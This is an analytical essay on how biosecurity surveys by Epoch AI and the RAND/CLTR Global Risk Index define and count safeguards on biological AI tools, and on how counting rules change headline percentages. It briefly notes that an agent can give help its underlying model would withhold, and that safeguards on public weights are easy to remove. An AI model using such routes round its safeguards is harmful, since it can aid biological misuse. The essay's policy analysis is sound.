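# What counts as a safeguard in surveys of biological and chemical AI tools

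## Biological and chemical AI tools and the surveys that count them

Biological and chemical AI tools are computer models that predict, analyze or design the molecules of living things, or the small molecules that act on them. Researchers use them to look for drugs, engineer enzymes and work out what a stretch of DNA does. Some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. Governments and biosecurity groups therefore want to know how many such tools exist, who can access them, and how many have a safeguard, meaning a measure the developer takes to reduce misuse. Since 2025, researchers have tried to answer these questions with surveys, in which they list tools, record each tool's attributes and calculate percentages.

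The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, presents two of those percentages side by side. It cites one study's finding that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were "fully open source", and another's that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had "any form of safeguards". The two studies worked from different lists, and the 61.5% measures openness, not safeguards. The figures therefore do not by themselves show that dangerous tools are both free for anyone to download and almost never safeguarded, though that may be true.

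### Kinds of tool

Protein structure predictors are probably the most familiar kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, and AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from that string as a set of three-dimensional coordinates. A biologist might use it to look at the predicted shape of an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium before spending months on the enzyme in the laboratory.

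Protein design works in the opposite direction. The user specifies a shape, or a site on some target, and the tool proposes strings of amino acids that should fold to fit. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released one such tool, RFdiffusion3, in December 2025. One harmless use would be designing an enzyme that breaks down plastic. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so someone still has to make and test them.

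Genomic language models learn statistical patterns in DNA, much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. DNABERT, the worked example in Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, was trained on the human reference genome and helps locate promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. Small-molecule generators propose chemical structures, such as compounds that should bind tightly to a protein involved in high blood pressure. Predictors of pathogen properties use the genetic sequence of a virus or bacterium to estimate its traits, such as whether an infection will resist a certain antibiotic.

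The remaining kinds work in ordinary language. A research agent is a program built around a language model that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses or running other tools. PaperQA2, which answers questions from the scientific literature, is a modest example. Frontier LLMs are the leading general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They can answer many biology questions, such as why a yeast culture has stopped growing, although they weren't built for biology.

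Definitions of biological tools differ on whether to include frontier LLMs. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as narrow but highly capable in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That description leaves out general-purpose chatbots. The research organization Epoch AI included frontier LLMs in its 2026 database, where they make up more than half of the tools with a safeguard. The distinction is getting harder to draw in practice. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, includes components of increasingly automated workflows among biological tools, and general-purpose agents can now operate specialized tools on a user's behalf.

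Tools for protein engineering and small-molecule design account for nearly half of Epoch's 2026 database, and universities made most of the tools in the database. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that a handful of companies produce the most advanced LLMs, whereas a fairly large number of research groups in many jurisdictions produce biological tools. A large AI company usually publishes a long safety document with each new model, but an academic group publishes a paper about its method, and a surveyor looking for safeguards often has little else to consult.

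### Weights, fine-tuning and dual use

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the tool. Most of the tools in Epoch AI's 2026 database have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. A tool with 50 million weights takes up roughly 200 megabytes, so an ordinary computer can store it and often run it. Evo 2, a genomic model from the Arc Institute and one of the largest biology-specific models, has 40 billion.

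A tool has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them. Users can then run the tool on their own machines, study it and modify it, which scientists value. But the developer gives up control. Zakaria (2026) writes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that nobody can recall a tool after release or restrict it effectively. A developer can instead keep the weights and offer the tool through a website or a programming interface, so that each request passes through the developer's computers.

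Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset, saves a great deal of work. DNABERT's developers needed about 25 days on eight graphics cards for the original training, but another group can adapt the trained model with a small set of labeled examples to find splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins the copy of a gene. Roughly a fifth of the tools in Epoch's 2026 database, 253 of 1,196, are fine-tuned versions of an existing model. Of those, 58 build on ESM-2, a protein language model trained on millions of protein sequences, so its developers' decisions about what to include in the training data affect dozens of entries in a survey.

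Dual use means that the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. As an example of the benefits, the Frontier Model Forum describes a biological model developed in 2025 that generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave and pointed to a possible route to therapy. Dual use is a harder problem with pathogens. A tool that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine developers prepare for them, but RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives this function as an example of what earned some tools its highest grade of concern. Both uses rely on the same predictions, so a developer can't simply remove the harmful one.

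### Why a sequence model cannot refuse as a chatbot does

When a user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the wording of the request often reveals its purpose. Because the chatbot also answers in words, developers can train it to reply "I can't help with that" when a request looks dangerous.

A structure predictor takes a string of amino-acid letters and returns coordinates. The string doesn't show who entered it or why, since a vaccine laboratory would enter exactly the same letters as a person with bad intentions, and a list of coordinates can't express a refusal. The same is true of a genomic model that takes a DNA sequence and returns a score. Zakaria makes the general point that existing approaches to AI governance were developed around LLMs, with their content filters and refusals, and do not fit biological design tools. Red-teaming has a similar history. GovAI explains that in the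 debate about chatbots, it means trying to elicit unacceptable answers, such as advice on building biological weapons, and that a tool that gives no advice needs some other kind of test.

The developer of a sequence model can still leave hazardous sequences out of the training data, limit who may use the tool, or add a separate program that compares inputs and outputs with known hazards. The separate program is dependable only where the tool runs on the developer's own computers. Bengio and colleagues also list training models to refuse queries about pathogenic viruses among the measures available for specialized tools, which is a rough counterpart to refusal by language models. Where a research agent uses a sequence model, the agent's language model may decline a request that the sequence model would have processed.

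Surveys have to record all of this in a single column. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, 95% of the frontier LLMs with safeguards filter requests or results during use, compared with 6% of the biology-specific models with safeguards. A survey coder who looked only for filters would miss most of the safeguards on biology-specific models.

### The three surveys

Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, published the earlier of its two surveys in 2025. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, presented a dataset of more than 360 models, funded by a grant from Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund for biosecurity. Because the dataset belongs to Epoch's much larger database of machine-learning models, it mainly covers scale, meaning how much computing power and data went into each model. Villalobos and Atanasov found that growth in scale had slowed after 2021. They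 also collected information on safeguards because of the dual-use concern, and found them in fewer than 3% of models. By June 1, 2025 the list had reached 368 models, and Epoch AI warned that it was not exhaustive and was probably missing some important models.

Misuse is much more central to the second Epoch survey than to the first. Sentinel Bio commissioned the survey, and Epoch AI published it on February 20, 2026 as *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain. It lists 1,196 models in nine categories. Its two stated aims were to understand the models' safeguards and other safety features, and to record how models relate to one another, along with facts such as release dates and training data. It found documented safeguards in 3.2% of models. Epoch calls the database an expansion, but it covers models released since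 about September 2024, while the earlier dataset concentrated on historically important models and significant releases of 2023 and 2024. The 3.2% is therefore not an update of the earlier figure for the same tools. For both surveys, Epoch shares the details on safeguards only on request, which is a sensible precaution but means outsiders can't check an individual entry without asking.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced the Global Risk Index of 2025. According to Zakaria of RAND Europe, it was meant to describe the current state of the art and provide a structured, repeatable way to assess the risk of individual tools, so that evaluators know which ones to examine in greater depth. The team gathered 1,131 tools, narrowed them to 57 and graded those by their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND reports that it graded 13 red, for high concern,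 and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The index recommended no immediate action for the other 29. The published index does not name the tools it graded. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid providing a list of targets. RAND is now building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory.

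The surveys are not fully independent. Epoch adapted the categories of its 2026 database from the Global Risk Index, and collaborators at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied the first version of the database's search terms. If those terms don't cover some kind of tool, it may well be missing from both lists.

The two figures in the *International AI Safety Report* describe different groups of tools. The 61.5% comes from the Global Risk Index and refers to just 13 red tools, of which 8 were fully open source. The 3% refers to 375 tools, very close to the number in Epoch's 2025 dataset, and covers tools of every level of risk. Neither figure is the share of high-risk tools that lack a safeguard, which is what a policymaker would most like to know. Both depend on which tools were included and what a developer had to have done and documented before a coder recorded a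 safeguard.

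## What gets onto the list and what counts as one tool

A tool usually gets into a survey because someone wrote a paper about it. Epoch AI's 2026 survey and the Global Risk Index both began with the scientific literature. Epoch recorded basic facts about every tool on its list, mostly by machine, while the Index team picked 57 tools and assessed them closely.

### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 tools

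Epoch AI wanted to include every notable tool and a broad range of lesser-known ones. Its researchers manually added the notable tools they already knew of and used an automated search to find the rest. They searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free indexes of scholarly papers, and ChemRxiv, a website where chemists post papers before a journal publishes them. The search found about 34,000 candidate papers.

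Each Semantic Scholar query combines phrases for a biological task with phrases for a technique. The protein engineering query finds papers that contain at least one of five phrases such as "protein design" or "protein folding", and at least one of six general terms such as "deep learning" or "neural network". Epoch AI describes eight queries, one per category, but its appendix lists nine. Eight match the categories of the Global Risk Index, and the ninth covers literature analysis and research agents. General-purpose models make up about 13% of the database but have no query of their own. They must have come in through the other queries, through OpenAlex or from the team's own knowledge.

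A smaller gap is that CRISPR is missing from the printed query for genetic modification. Epoch's codebook, the written rules for recording each tool, lists the design of CRISPR guide RNAs (short molecules that steer a gene-editing enzyme to its target) under that category. The team searched OpenAlex by concept as well as by keyword, which may have filled gaps of this kind.

Epoch AI then used GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to label each candidate paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on its title and abstract. The team kept the maybes, because at this stage missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an irrelevant one. A second screening used the full text, but the team's software failed to download 643 papers. Staff downloaded 478 of those by hand and dropped the other 165, which they would have had to buy one at a time.

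Losing 165 papers probably had little effect on the survey's result. Even if each had introduced one tool without a safeguard, the share of tools with a safeguard would fall only from 3.2% to about 2.8%. Some would presumably have failed the second screening anyway. The effect of the screenings is harder to judge, because Epoch AI doesn't report how many papers passed each one, or how often the language model wrongly rejected a paper.

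Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted facts from the papers that remained. It made separate passes for general information, safeguards and categories, and had to support what it recorded with exact quotations. Researchers checked every entry with a reported safeguard, but they reviewed the full record for only 72 of the 1,196 tools, which they called "notable".

A tool could qualify as notable if a prominent person or group made it, if its code had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub (roughly, bookmarks by other programmers), or if its paper had more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Epoch AI also added some tools at its own discretion. Citations take time to accumulate, and the team counted them on February 2, 2026, so few tools from late 2025 could have qualified through citations. Because the notable tools are a selection of prominent ones, a percentage for them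 is weak evidence about the tools most useful to someone planning harm.

### From more than 1,100 tools to 57

The Global Risk Index relied more on people. Zakaria explains that the team defined eight categories and collected 1,131 tools: 890 from the literature, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. The team shortlisted 367 with potential frontier capabilities (roughly, those at the state of the art) and chose a "minimal set" of 57 from these.

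*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives a different total of 1,107, citing the published Index of 2025. Both sources report 76 countries and 57 assessed tools, and neither explains the difference of 24. Later additions or a different treatment of duplicates could account for it, but that is a guess. The discrepancy doesn't affect the well-known percentages, because they all refer to the 57 assessed tools or a subset of them.

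How the team chose the 57 matters much more. It aimed to include different tasks within each category, different tool types and architectures, and different capabilities relevant to misuse. That makes sense for finding out what kinds of risk exist and which tools need a closer look, but a set chosen for variety doesn't have the same proportions as the list it came from. Suppose a shortlist contained 100 protein engineering tools and 10 tools for designing viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. If the team took seven of each, viral vector tools would be half of the selection but about 9% of the shortlist.

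The 23% of tools with the highest grade of concern is therefore a share of those 57, and multiplying it by 1,131 doesn't show that about 260 tools deserve that grade. Most of the 57 appeared in the 18 months before the assessment, according to Zakaria, so the percentage gives little weight to older tools that many laboratories still use.

### What the searches miss

GovAI recommends that governments regularly survey the literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities, partly because testing them could itself be dangerous and expensive. But the literature contains only what developers decide to publish.

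Companies keep some of their best tools private. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the drug-discovery companies Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models. This may prevent some misuse, as NTI says, but it also makes it harder to know what the models can do. Epoch AI also says it has limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build in-house. Because private tools are the hardest for outsiders to obtain, leaving them out of a survey probably makes biological AI as a whole look more open than it is. The omission matters much less to someone who only wants to know what an outsider could download.

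A tool can also be public without a paper. Its developer might put the code on GitHub with a page of instructions, or offer the tool through a company website. One person NTI interviewed noted that a growing number of companies sell biological design as an online service. Experts supplied 196 of the 1,131 tools in the Index, about one in six, which gives a rough idea of how much a literature search can miss. Some of those tools surely have papers that the search terms failed to match, so the figure doesn't show how many tools have no paper.

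New tools are also missing. RAND calls the existing assessments "mostly static", and its planned Risk Index Observatory is meant to fix this with automated web searches that detect tools soon after release. A language model would first sort the tools by their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones it selected. Web searches could in principle also find tools that have no paper.

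Lists can also omit well-known tools. In April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues used Epoch's data at a hackathon to map which laws and policies apply to protein engineering tools. ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein design tool, was missing. The newer versions of RFdiffusion were in the protein engineering data, but Epoch's general database of AI models had only the original. They take this difference as a sign that general databases undercount specialized tools.

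Release dates explain part of this. Epoch's 2026 database covers tools from about September 2024 onward, so neither ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, nor the original RFdiffusion, released in 2023, belongs in it. The dates don't explain why the general database lacks the newer versions of RFdiffusion, so Manlangit and colleagues may well be right about that.

The ESM protein models posed a different problem. Epoch files them under "general purpose", so a search for protein engineering tools doesn't return them. Part of the cause is that the codebook has conflicting instructions for ESM-2. It lists ESM as an example of a general-purpose model, but it also requires coders to file any model that deals only with proteins under the specific category.

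Some tools belong in several categories. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a list of what developers have publicly said and done about biosecurity, describes AlphaFold 3 as a tool for protein and small-molecule design that can also help predict pathogen properties. Epoch AI assigns each tool one primary category and records any others separately. This choice affects every single-category percentage but not the total of 1,196.

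### How much chemistry the surveys cover

Both surveys cover chemistry mainly through small-molecule design, which usually means drug design. In this category, Epoch's codebook includes tools that generate new molecules, predict whether a drug will bind to its target, or plan how to make a compound by working backward to simpler ingredients. It also puts peptides, short chains of typically fewer than 50 amino acids, in this category. Of the 1,009 tools with information about their training data, 69 used ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules and their measured effects.

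Simple property predictors are a borderline case. Chemists have long used statistical models called QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models to estimate properties such as solubility from a compound's structure. The codebook excludes simple models of this sort if they only screen compounds and can't generate new ones, but it accepts property prediction as part of design. A model that estimates whether a compound will damage the liver would probably qualify if its paper used the estimates to improve a drug candidate, but probably not if the paper used them only to sort a catalog of existing compounds.

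Both surveys mostly leave out chemical tools unrelated to biology. Neither has a category for tools that design battery materials, industrial catalysts or plastics. Chemistry agents also fit poorly. Chan and colleagues describe one, Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and carry them out on automated laboratory equipment. It dates from 2023, too early for Epoch's database, but a similar agent released in 2025 would have had no obvious place there, because the codebook specifies agents that do biological research.

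The surveys cover drug-like molecules fairly well and the rest of chemistry hardly at all, so a reader who takes "3% of tools have a safeguard" as a finding about chemical AI in general is assuming more than the surveys measured. This gap matters because misuse is a concern in chemistry as well as biology. Chan and colleagues point out that a model built for drug discovery has also produced lists of candidate toxic molecules.

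### What counts as one tool

Developers often release the same model in several sizes. Under Epoch's codebook, each official version gets a separate entry, so a paper that introduces a small, a medium and a large version adds three tools to the list. If the paper also describes a safeguard, all three may count as having one, because the extraction prompt for safeguards covers the paper as a whole.

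Because so few tools have safeguards, the way a survey counts a single family of tools can change the result. If three tools on a list of 100 have a safeguard, the share is 3%. If one of those three comes in five sizes and the survey counts each size separately, the share becomes 7 out of 104, or 6.7%, even though the developers have done nothing differently.

ESM3 is an example of a model whose versions differ. Epoch AI reports that ESM3's developers left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data for the open-weights version. If a survey has one entry for all of ESM3, a coder has to decide whether a measure taken for one version is enough to mark the whole family as having a safeguard. Separate entries avoid this problem, but they give more weight to developers who release many versions.

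When a paper calls its tool only "our method" or "the proposed network", the extraction model records it as "[Unnamed model]". A network that a doctoral student trained for a single paper then counts as much as Evo 2. This is reasonable for a survey of what researchers publish, but it makes the headline percentage less useful for estimating what people use, because a tool with thousands of users counts the same as one that nobody has run since its paper came out.

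Many research agents rely on an existing model rather than a newly trained one. Epoch's codebook labels these agents "wrappers", treats them as a high priority, and counts each as a separate tool. It also records which models each one calls. The codebook's example is PaperQA2, which calls GPT-4.

Zakaria argues that a biological tool's risk changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI that can plan, or builds it into an agent that repeats and improves its own work. If so, the combination deserves its own entry, but the language model may then appear on the list twice, once as a frontier LLM and once inside the agent.

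Epoch AI may also have missed some wrappers. Its screening was supposed to discard papers that didn't describe training a model, and a wrapper may involve no training. The database includes agents, so the screening can't have applied that rule strictly. But the appendix includes only the instructions for extraction, not those for screening, so outsiders can't tell how many wrappers were rejected.

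Fine-tuned models are the most common of the hard cases that Epoch AI counts, making up 253 of the 1,196 entries. Of these, 58 build on ESM-2, 15 on ProtBERT, another protein language model, and seven each on AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2. A group that adapts ESM-2 to find the binding sites of enzymes has made something that other scientists can use and cite, so a separate entry makes sense. But nearly all the information in the adapted model's weights may come from the original training, for which the group was not responsible.

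### Whether a derived tool inherits a safeguard

Suppose the developers of a base model left dangerous sequences out of its training data, and another group then fine-tunes the model to predict how stable an enzyme is at high temperatures. The second group's paper doesn't mention misuse. Epoch's codebook has no rule for whether a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's safeguards. It requires a concrete action described in the paper, so the coder would most likely record no safeguard for the enzyme tool, even though the dangerous sequences are missing from its training too.

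Whether the safeguard carries over to a fine-tuned model depends on the kind of safeguard. Leaving data out of training affects the weights, and a fine-tuned model starts from those weights, so the protection may persist if the new training data are harmless. This is not guaranteed, however, and Epoch AI cautions that some safeguards are easy to remove once the weights are public. A filter on the original developer's website has no effect on a fine-tuned copy that runs on someone else's computer.

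By contrast, a wrapper such as an agent that calls a frontier LLM usually sends its requests to the LLM company's computers, where the company's filters still apply. A survey could reasonably count those filters as protection for the agent, even if the agent's developers added none of their own. The protection may be incomplete, though, since Chan and colleagues report that an agent can provide help that the underlying model would have withheld.

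An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A survey lists 100 tools, of which 80 were trained from scratch and 20 are fine-tuned versions of one of those 80. This base model has a safeguard, because its developers left dangerous sequences out of its training data. Two other tools trained from scratch also have safeguards. None of the 20 papers about the fine-tuned versions mentions a safeguard, and five of those versions were fine-tuned on the kind of data that the base model's developers had left out.

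| Counting rule | Tools with a safeguard | Tools counted | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge each tool only by its own paper | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Every fine-tuned version inherits the safeguard | 23 | 100 | 23% |
| A version inherits it unless its new data include the excluded kind | 18 | 100 | 18% |
| Count the base model and its versions as one tool | 3 | 80 | 3.75% |

Every row covers the same tools. A newspaper could correctly report that 3% of them have a safeguard, or that nearly a quarter do, depending on which rule it used.

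Real figures would change less, but still noticeably. About 38 of the tools in Epoch's 2026 database have a safeguard. If a survey counted a base model with 58 fine-tuned versions as having one, and counted all 58 versions as inheriting it, the number would rise to at least 96 and the share from 3.2% to about 8%, even though no developer had done anything new.

The first rule is right for measuring how many developers take their own precautions, because it gives nobody credit for another group's work. It is a poor guide to what a person with bad intentions could do with the tools. Finding that out would mean examining what each derived tool can still do, which isn't possible in a survey of papers covering a thousand tools. A practical compromise is to publish separate percentages for tools trained from scratch and for fine-tuned ones. The database already links each fine-tuned tool to its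 base, so anyone Epoch AI allows to see the safeguard data could calculate both.

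## How surveys define and code a safeguard

In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, a language model made the first decision about whether each listed tool had a safeguard, following the codebook in Appendix D of the report. The codebook's rules are strict about what a developer must have done and why, but they don't quite match the categories in the published results.

### The rules in Epoch's codebook

A safeguard must be a "concrete action" that reduces the risk of misuse or a biological hazard. Acknowledging that a tool could be misused does not count, nor does arguing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The language model records separately whether a paper acknowledges a risk and whether the developers did anything about it, so a tool can have a "Yes" for acknowledging risk and nothing under safeguards. Epoch AI does not report how many papers acknowledged a risk, so readers cannot tell how many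 developers had thought about misuse without describing any action.

The codebook has four types of safeguard:

| Type | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Removing hazardous data, such as sequences from dangerous pathogens, for safety reasons | Removing duplicates or poor-quality sequences; leaving data out for copyright reasons; only considering a removal |
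| Pre-release evaluation | Testing before release whether the tool can produce something dangerous | Ordinary accuracy tests; general claims that the tool is safe |
| Pre-release risk assessment | Formal threat modeling, a documented risk analysis or expert consultation before the decision to release | An opinion that the risks are small; a justification written after the fact |
| Post-training safety techniques | Training the model to refuse hazardous requests; blocking hazardous outputs; screening what users enter | Ordinary output formatting; limits on the number of requests for operational reasons; unspecified "safety measures" |

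If a paper describes none of these, the coder enters "None described". The wording is accurate because a developer may have taken a precaution without describing it in the paper.

An action counts as a safeguard only if the developer took it to prevent misuse. Suppose two groups train the same kind of model on the same protein database, and both remove all the viral proteins. One group says it removed them because they could help someone do harm. The other says it removed them because they are unusual and make the predictions less accurate. The two tools might be identical, but only the first group's tool counts as having a safeguard. The rule therefore measures developers' precautions rather than what their tools can do.

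The rules set no minimum quality standard. Two staff members spending an afternoon trying to make a model produce a dangerous sequence counts as a pre-release evaluation, and so does three months of testing by an outside laboratory. The coder notes whether insiders or outsiders ran the evaluation, but not how thorough it was. Epoch AI also says it did not assess whether any safeguard works. That would have been hard to do consistently because, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge how effective developers' safeguards are or how they compare across models.

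Appendix D contains the safeguard rules twice, once in a long prompt about each tool's general attributes and once in a shorter prompt about safeguards alone. The two versions are nearly the same, but they differ on expert consultation. Both define a risk assessment to include consulting experts before release, but the long prompt adds that a statement such as "we consulted on biosecurity" does not count unless the authors describe a measure they put in place.

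A paper might include the sentence "We discussed the tool with two biosecurity specialists before releasing the code." A coder could reasonably record this as a risk assessment under the short prompt, but would more likely record "None described" under the long one. Epoch AI doesn't explain which answer it kept when the two prompts produced different ones. A person probably looked at most such cases during the manual check of reported safeguards.

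### Where the results depart from the codebook

The largest mismatch concerns access restrictions. When Epoch AI describes safeguards in its results, it includes "restrictions on who can access the model", and it reports that 62% of the frontier LLMs with safeguards restrict access in this way. Neither prompt has a safeguard type for access restrictions. The long prompt records whether a tool has open weights, a programming interface or a web page, but not why the developer chose that form of access. A developer might offer a tool only through a website to prevent misuse, to charge for it, or because most biologists prefer not to install software.

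Epoch's researchers may have added access restrictions by hand for the notable tools, which include many of the frontier LLMs. But an obscure tool whose only precaution was an access restriction would probably have been missed. The language model had no suitable type to assign, so it would have entered "None described", and nobody would have checked the entry afterward. The published 3.2% could therefore be too low, with any errors mainly among lesser-known tools. Outsiders can't estimate how far off the figure might be without the redacted data.

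The codebook and the results also treat filters differently. Under the codebook, a program that blocks hazardous outputs is a post-training safety technique. The results have a separate category for "inference-time filtering", meaning checks while someone is using the model. Among biology-specific models with safeguards, 6% have inference-time filtering, 65% have post-training safety techniques and 35% have filtered training data. These percentages fit a group of 17 tools, with one, 11 and six in those categories.

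It isn't clear what safeguards those 11 tools have. The codebook now puts filters in their own category, so its remaining examples of post-training techniques are training a model to refuse and giving it standing safety instructions. Neither makes much sense for a model that turns a DNA sequence into a score. Some of the 11 may be research agents, whose language models can refuse a request. Epoch AI treats at least one agent, Google's AI Co-Scientist, as biology-specific when it discusses evaluations. Others may have filters that nobody moved to the new category. Moving those filters wouldn't change the total number of tools with safeguards.

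Counting evaluations and risk assessments as safeguards could change the total. They are two of the codebook's four types, but the results report them separately from safeguards: 2.5% of tools have a documented risk assessment, 2.3% have a risk-related evaluation, and 3% have at least one. Epoch AI's 3.2% figure for safeguards very likely excludes them, since neither its description of safeguards nor its breakdown by type mentions them, but Epoch AI doesn't say so outright.

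Applying Appendix D literally could raise the share of tools with a safeguard from 3.2% to roughly 5%, based on the published percentages. These correspond to about 30 tools with a risk assessment and 28 with an evaluation. Frontier LLMs account for 60% of the assessments and 68% of the evaluations, and 95% of frontier LLMs already have a safeguard. That leaves about 12 assessments and nine evaluations among the other tools. If these belonged to 21 different tools, none of them already counted as having a safeguard, the number of tools with a safeguard would rise from 38 to 59, or about 5% of the database. If they all belonged to tools already counted, the share would remain 3.2%.

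Villalobos and Atanasov's 2025 survey used a different list of example safeguards: "data filtering, risk evaluations, inference-time refusal, and access controls." Risk evaluations therefore count toward the 2025 figure, whereas the 2026 figure very likely leaves them out. Both the definition and the list of tools changed between the surveys, so the two 3% results don't show that the rate held steady. Removing evaluations from the 2025 count could lower it or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it.

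Villalobos and Atanasov do not include licenses among their examples of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "any form of safeguards" with the 3% figure, and a reader could easily take that phrase to include a license that forbids harmful use.

Epoch AI could clear up most of this by publishing the safeguard categories its researchers finally used, with a sentence on how each relates to the prompts. Those categories are not public, because its appendix lists the database's fields but omits the ones for safeguards. Publishing them would reveal nothing about any particular tool and would let outsiders apply the same definition to other tools.

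### Whether an evaluation is a safeguard

*Evaluation* here means a test of what a model can do, especially what it can do that might cause harm. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* gives roughly this definition and mentions multiple-choice questions, red-teaming and randomized trials as examples. An evaluation isn't a safeguard if a safeguard is something that gets in the way of misuse. For example, when a team tests whether its protein design tool can propose new versions of a known toxin, the test itself doesn't change what the tool can do or create any new obstacle for a person who downloads it.

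The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, distinguishes safeguards from evaluations. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines safeguards as "technical interventions" that developers use to prevent people from getting harmful information or actions out of a system. An evaluation tests whether those interventions work, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses the term the same way. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* likewise discusses evaluations and built-in safeguards as two approaches to reducing risk, and notes that both apply only after a model has been developed.

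An evaluation can itself create a risk. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, point out that testers may have to carry out a task that is also a step in developing a biological weapon. Building the test could then give other people information about how to do that task. It would be odd to count an evaluation as a tool's safeguard when it might, if badly handled, make misuse easier.

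The opposing argument is that evaluations affect what developers do next. The UK Government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety*, an early guide to safety practices for AI companies, presents evaluations and red-teaming as ways to make better decisions about training, securing and deploying a model. Smith and colleagues report that leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to let AISI evaluate their models before release and to address the problems it found. Because the companies agreed to act on the results, these evaluations may well prevent some misuse. Epoch's codebook gives a related example under risk assessment, in which a team delays its release because of its threat model. A delay temporarily prevents public access to the tool, which is more than many documented safeguards achieve.

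But only a few large companies made that promise. A university group that tests its own protein model is usually accountable to nobody, so the value of the test depends on what the group does afterward. If it finds a problem and restricts access or retrains the model without certain data, a survey can count that step, and counting the evaluation as well would add nothing.

The harder case is a group that tests its tool, finds nothing worrying and releases it unchanged. The tool has no safeguard and perhaps needs none, but a survey with a single column for safeguards would group it with hundreds of tools that nobody has tested. This is a good reason to record evaluations separately, as Epoch's published results do. It would be better still to record what happened next, for example "tested and released unchanged" or "tested and then restricted", which would take some extra reading for only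 about 28 tools in the 2026 database.

The same question applies to risk assessments, which are harder to code. Smith and colleagues explain that an assessment draws on published literature and conversations with experts, and may not involve testing the tool. They recommend starting with assessments for biological tools because the tools vary so much. For instance, a test for toxin design is useless for a tool that assembles genomes from fragments of DNA. Assessments also cost less than evaluations, so governments can cover more tools.

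An assessment is also easy to claim because it can take little effort. A developer who spends an hour thinking about misuse and writes a paragraph about it has done a small risk assessment in the everyday sense. The codebook excludes this by requiring something formal or documented, or a consultation with experts. Careful coders would rarely disagree about whether a team had removed viral sequences from its training data, but they could still disagree about a paragraph that mentions an "internal review" but omits who conducted it and what they considered.

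### Definitions made for other purposes

Most published lists of safeguards were designed to help developers choose safeguards, not for counting them. The most detailed list for biology is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It mainly covers frontier LLMs and catastrophic misuse, but the Forum notes that many of the measures may also suit specialized biological tools.

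The taxonomy has five groups. Capability limitation means keeping dangerous knowledge or abilities out of a model, for example by filtering its training data. Behavioral alignment means training the model to respond safely, including by refusing. Detection and intervention covers automated monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. Access control determines who can use the model and which capabilities they can use. Supporting ecosystem mitigations are ways for AI developers to help other organizations, such as companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences.

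Epoch's codebook has no equivalent of the ecosystem group, and one would be hard to add because the survey records one tool at a time. An AI company that shares information about threats with DNA manufacturers, for example, may make misuse harder whichever tool a person has used. The Forum's list also contains experimental measures, such as secretly slowing the model down for a user who seems to intend harm. Including them makes sense in a list of options, but a survey coder needs to know that the developer actually used the measure.

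Evaluations and risk assessments aren't in any of the five groups. The Frontier Model Forum gives them a supporting role, saying developers should use structured assessments to choose their safeguards and then test whether the safeguards work. This is close to AISI's position and Epoch's published results, but further from Epoch's codebook.

The Forum describes access control as widely used for both LLMs and biological tools, and data filtering as increasingly common for biological tools. In July 2025, it said that behavioral alignment and detection had "only been theorized" for biological tools. Epoch's results are nearly the opposite. Post-training techniques are the most common type it reports for biology-specific models with safeguards, and it gives no figure for access restrictions on those models.

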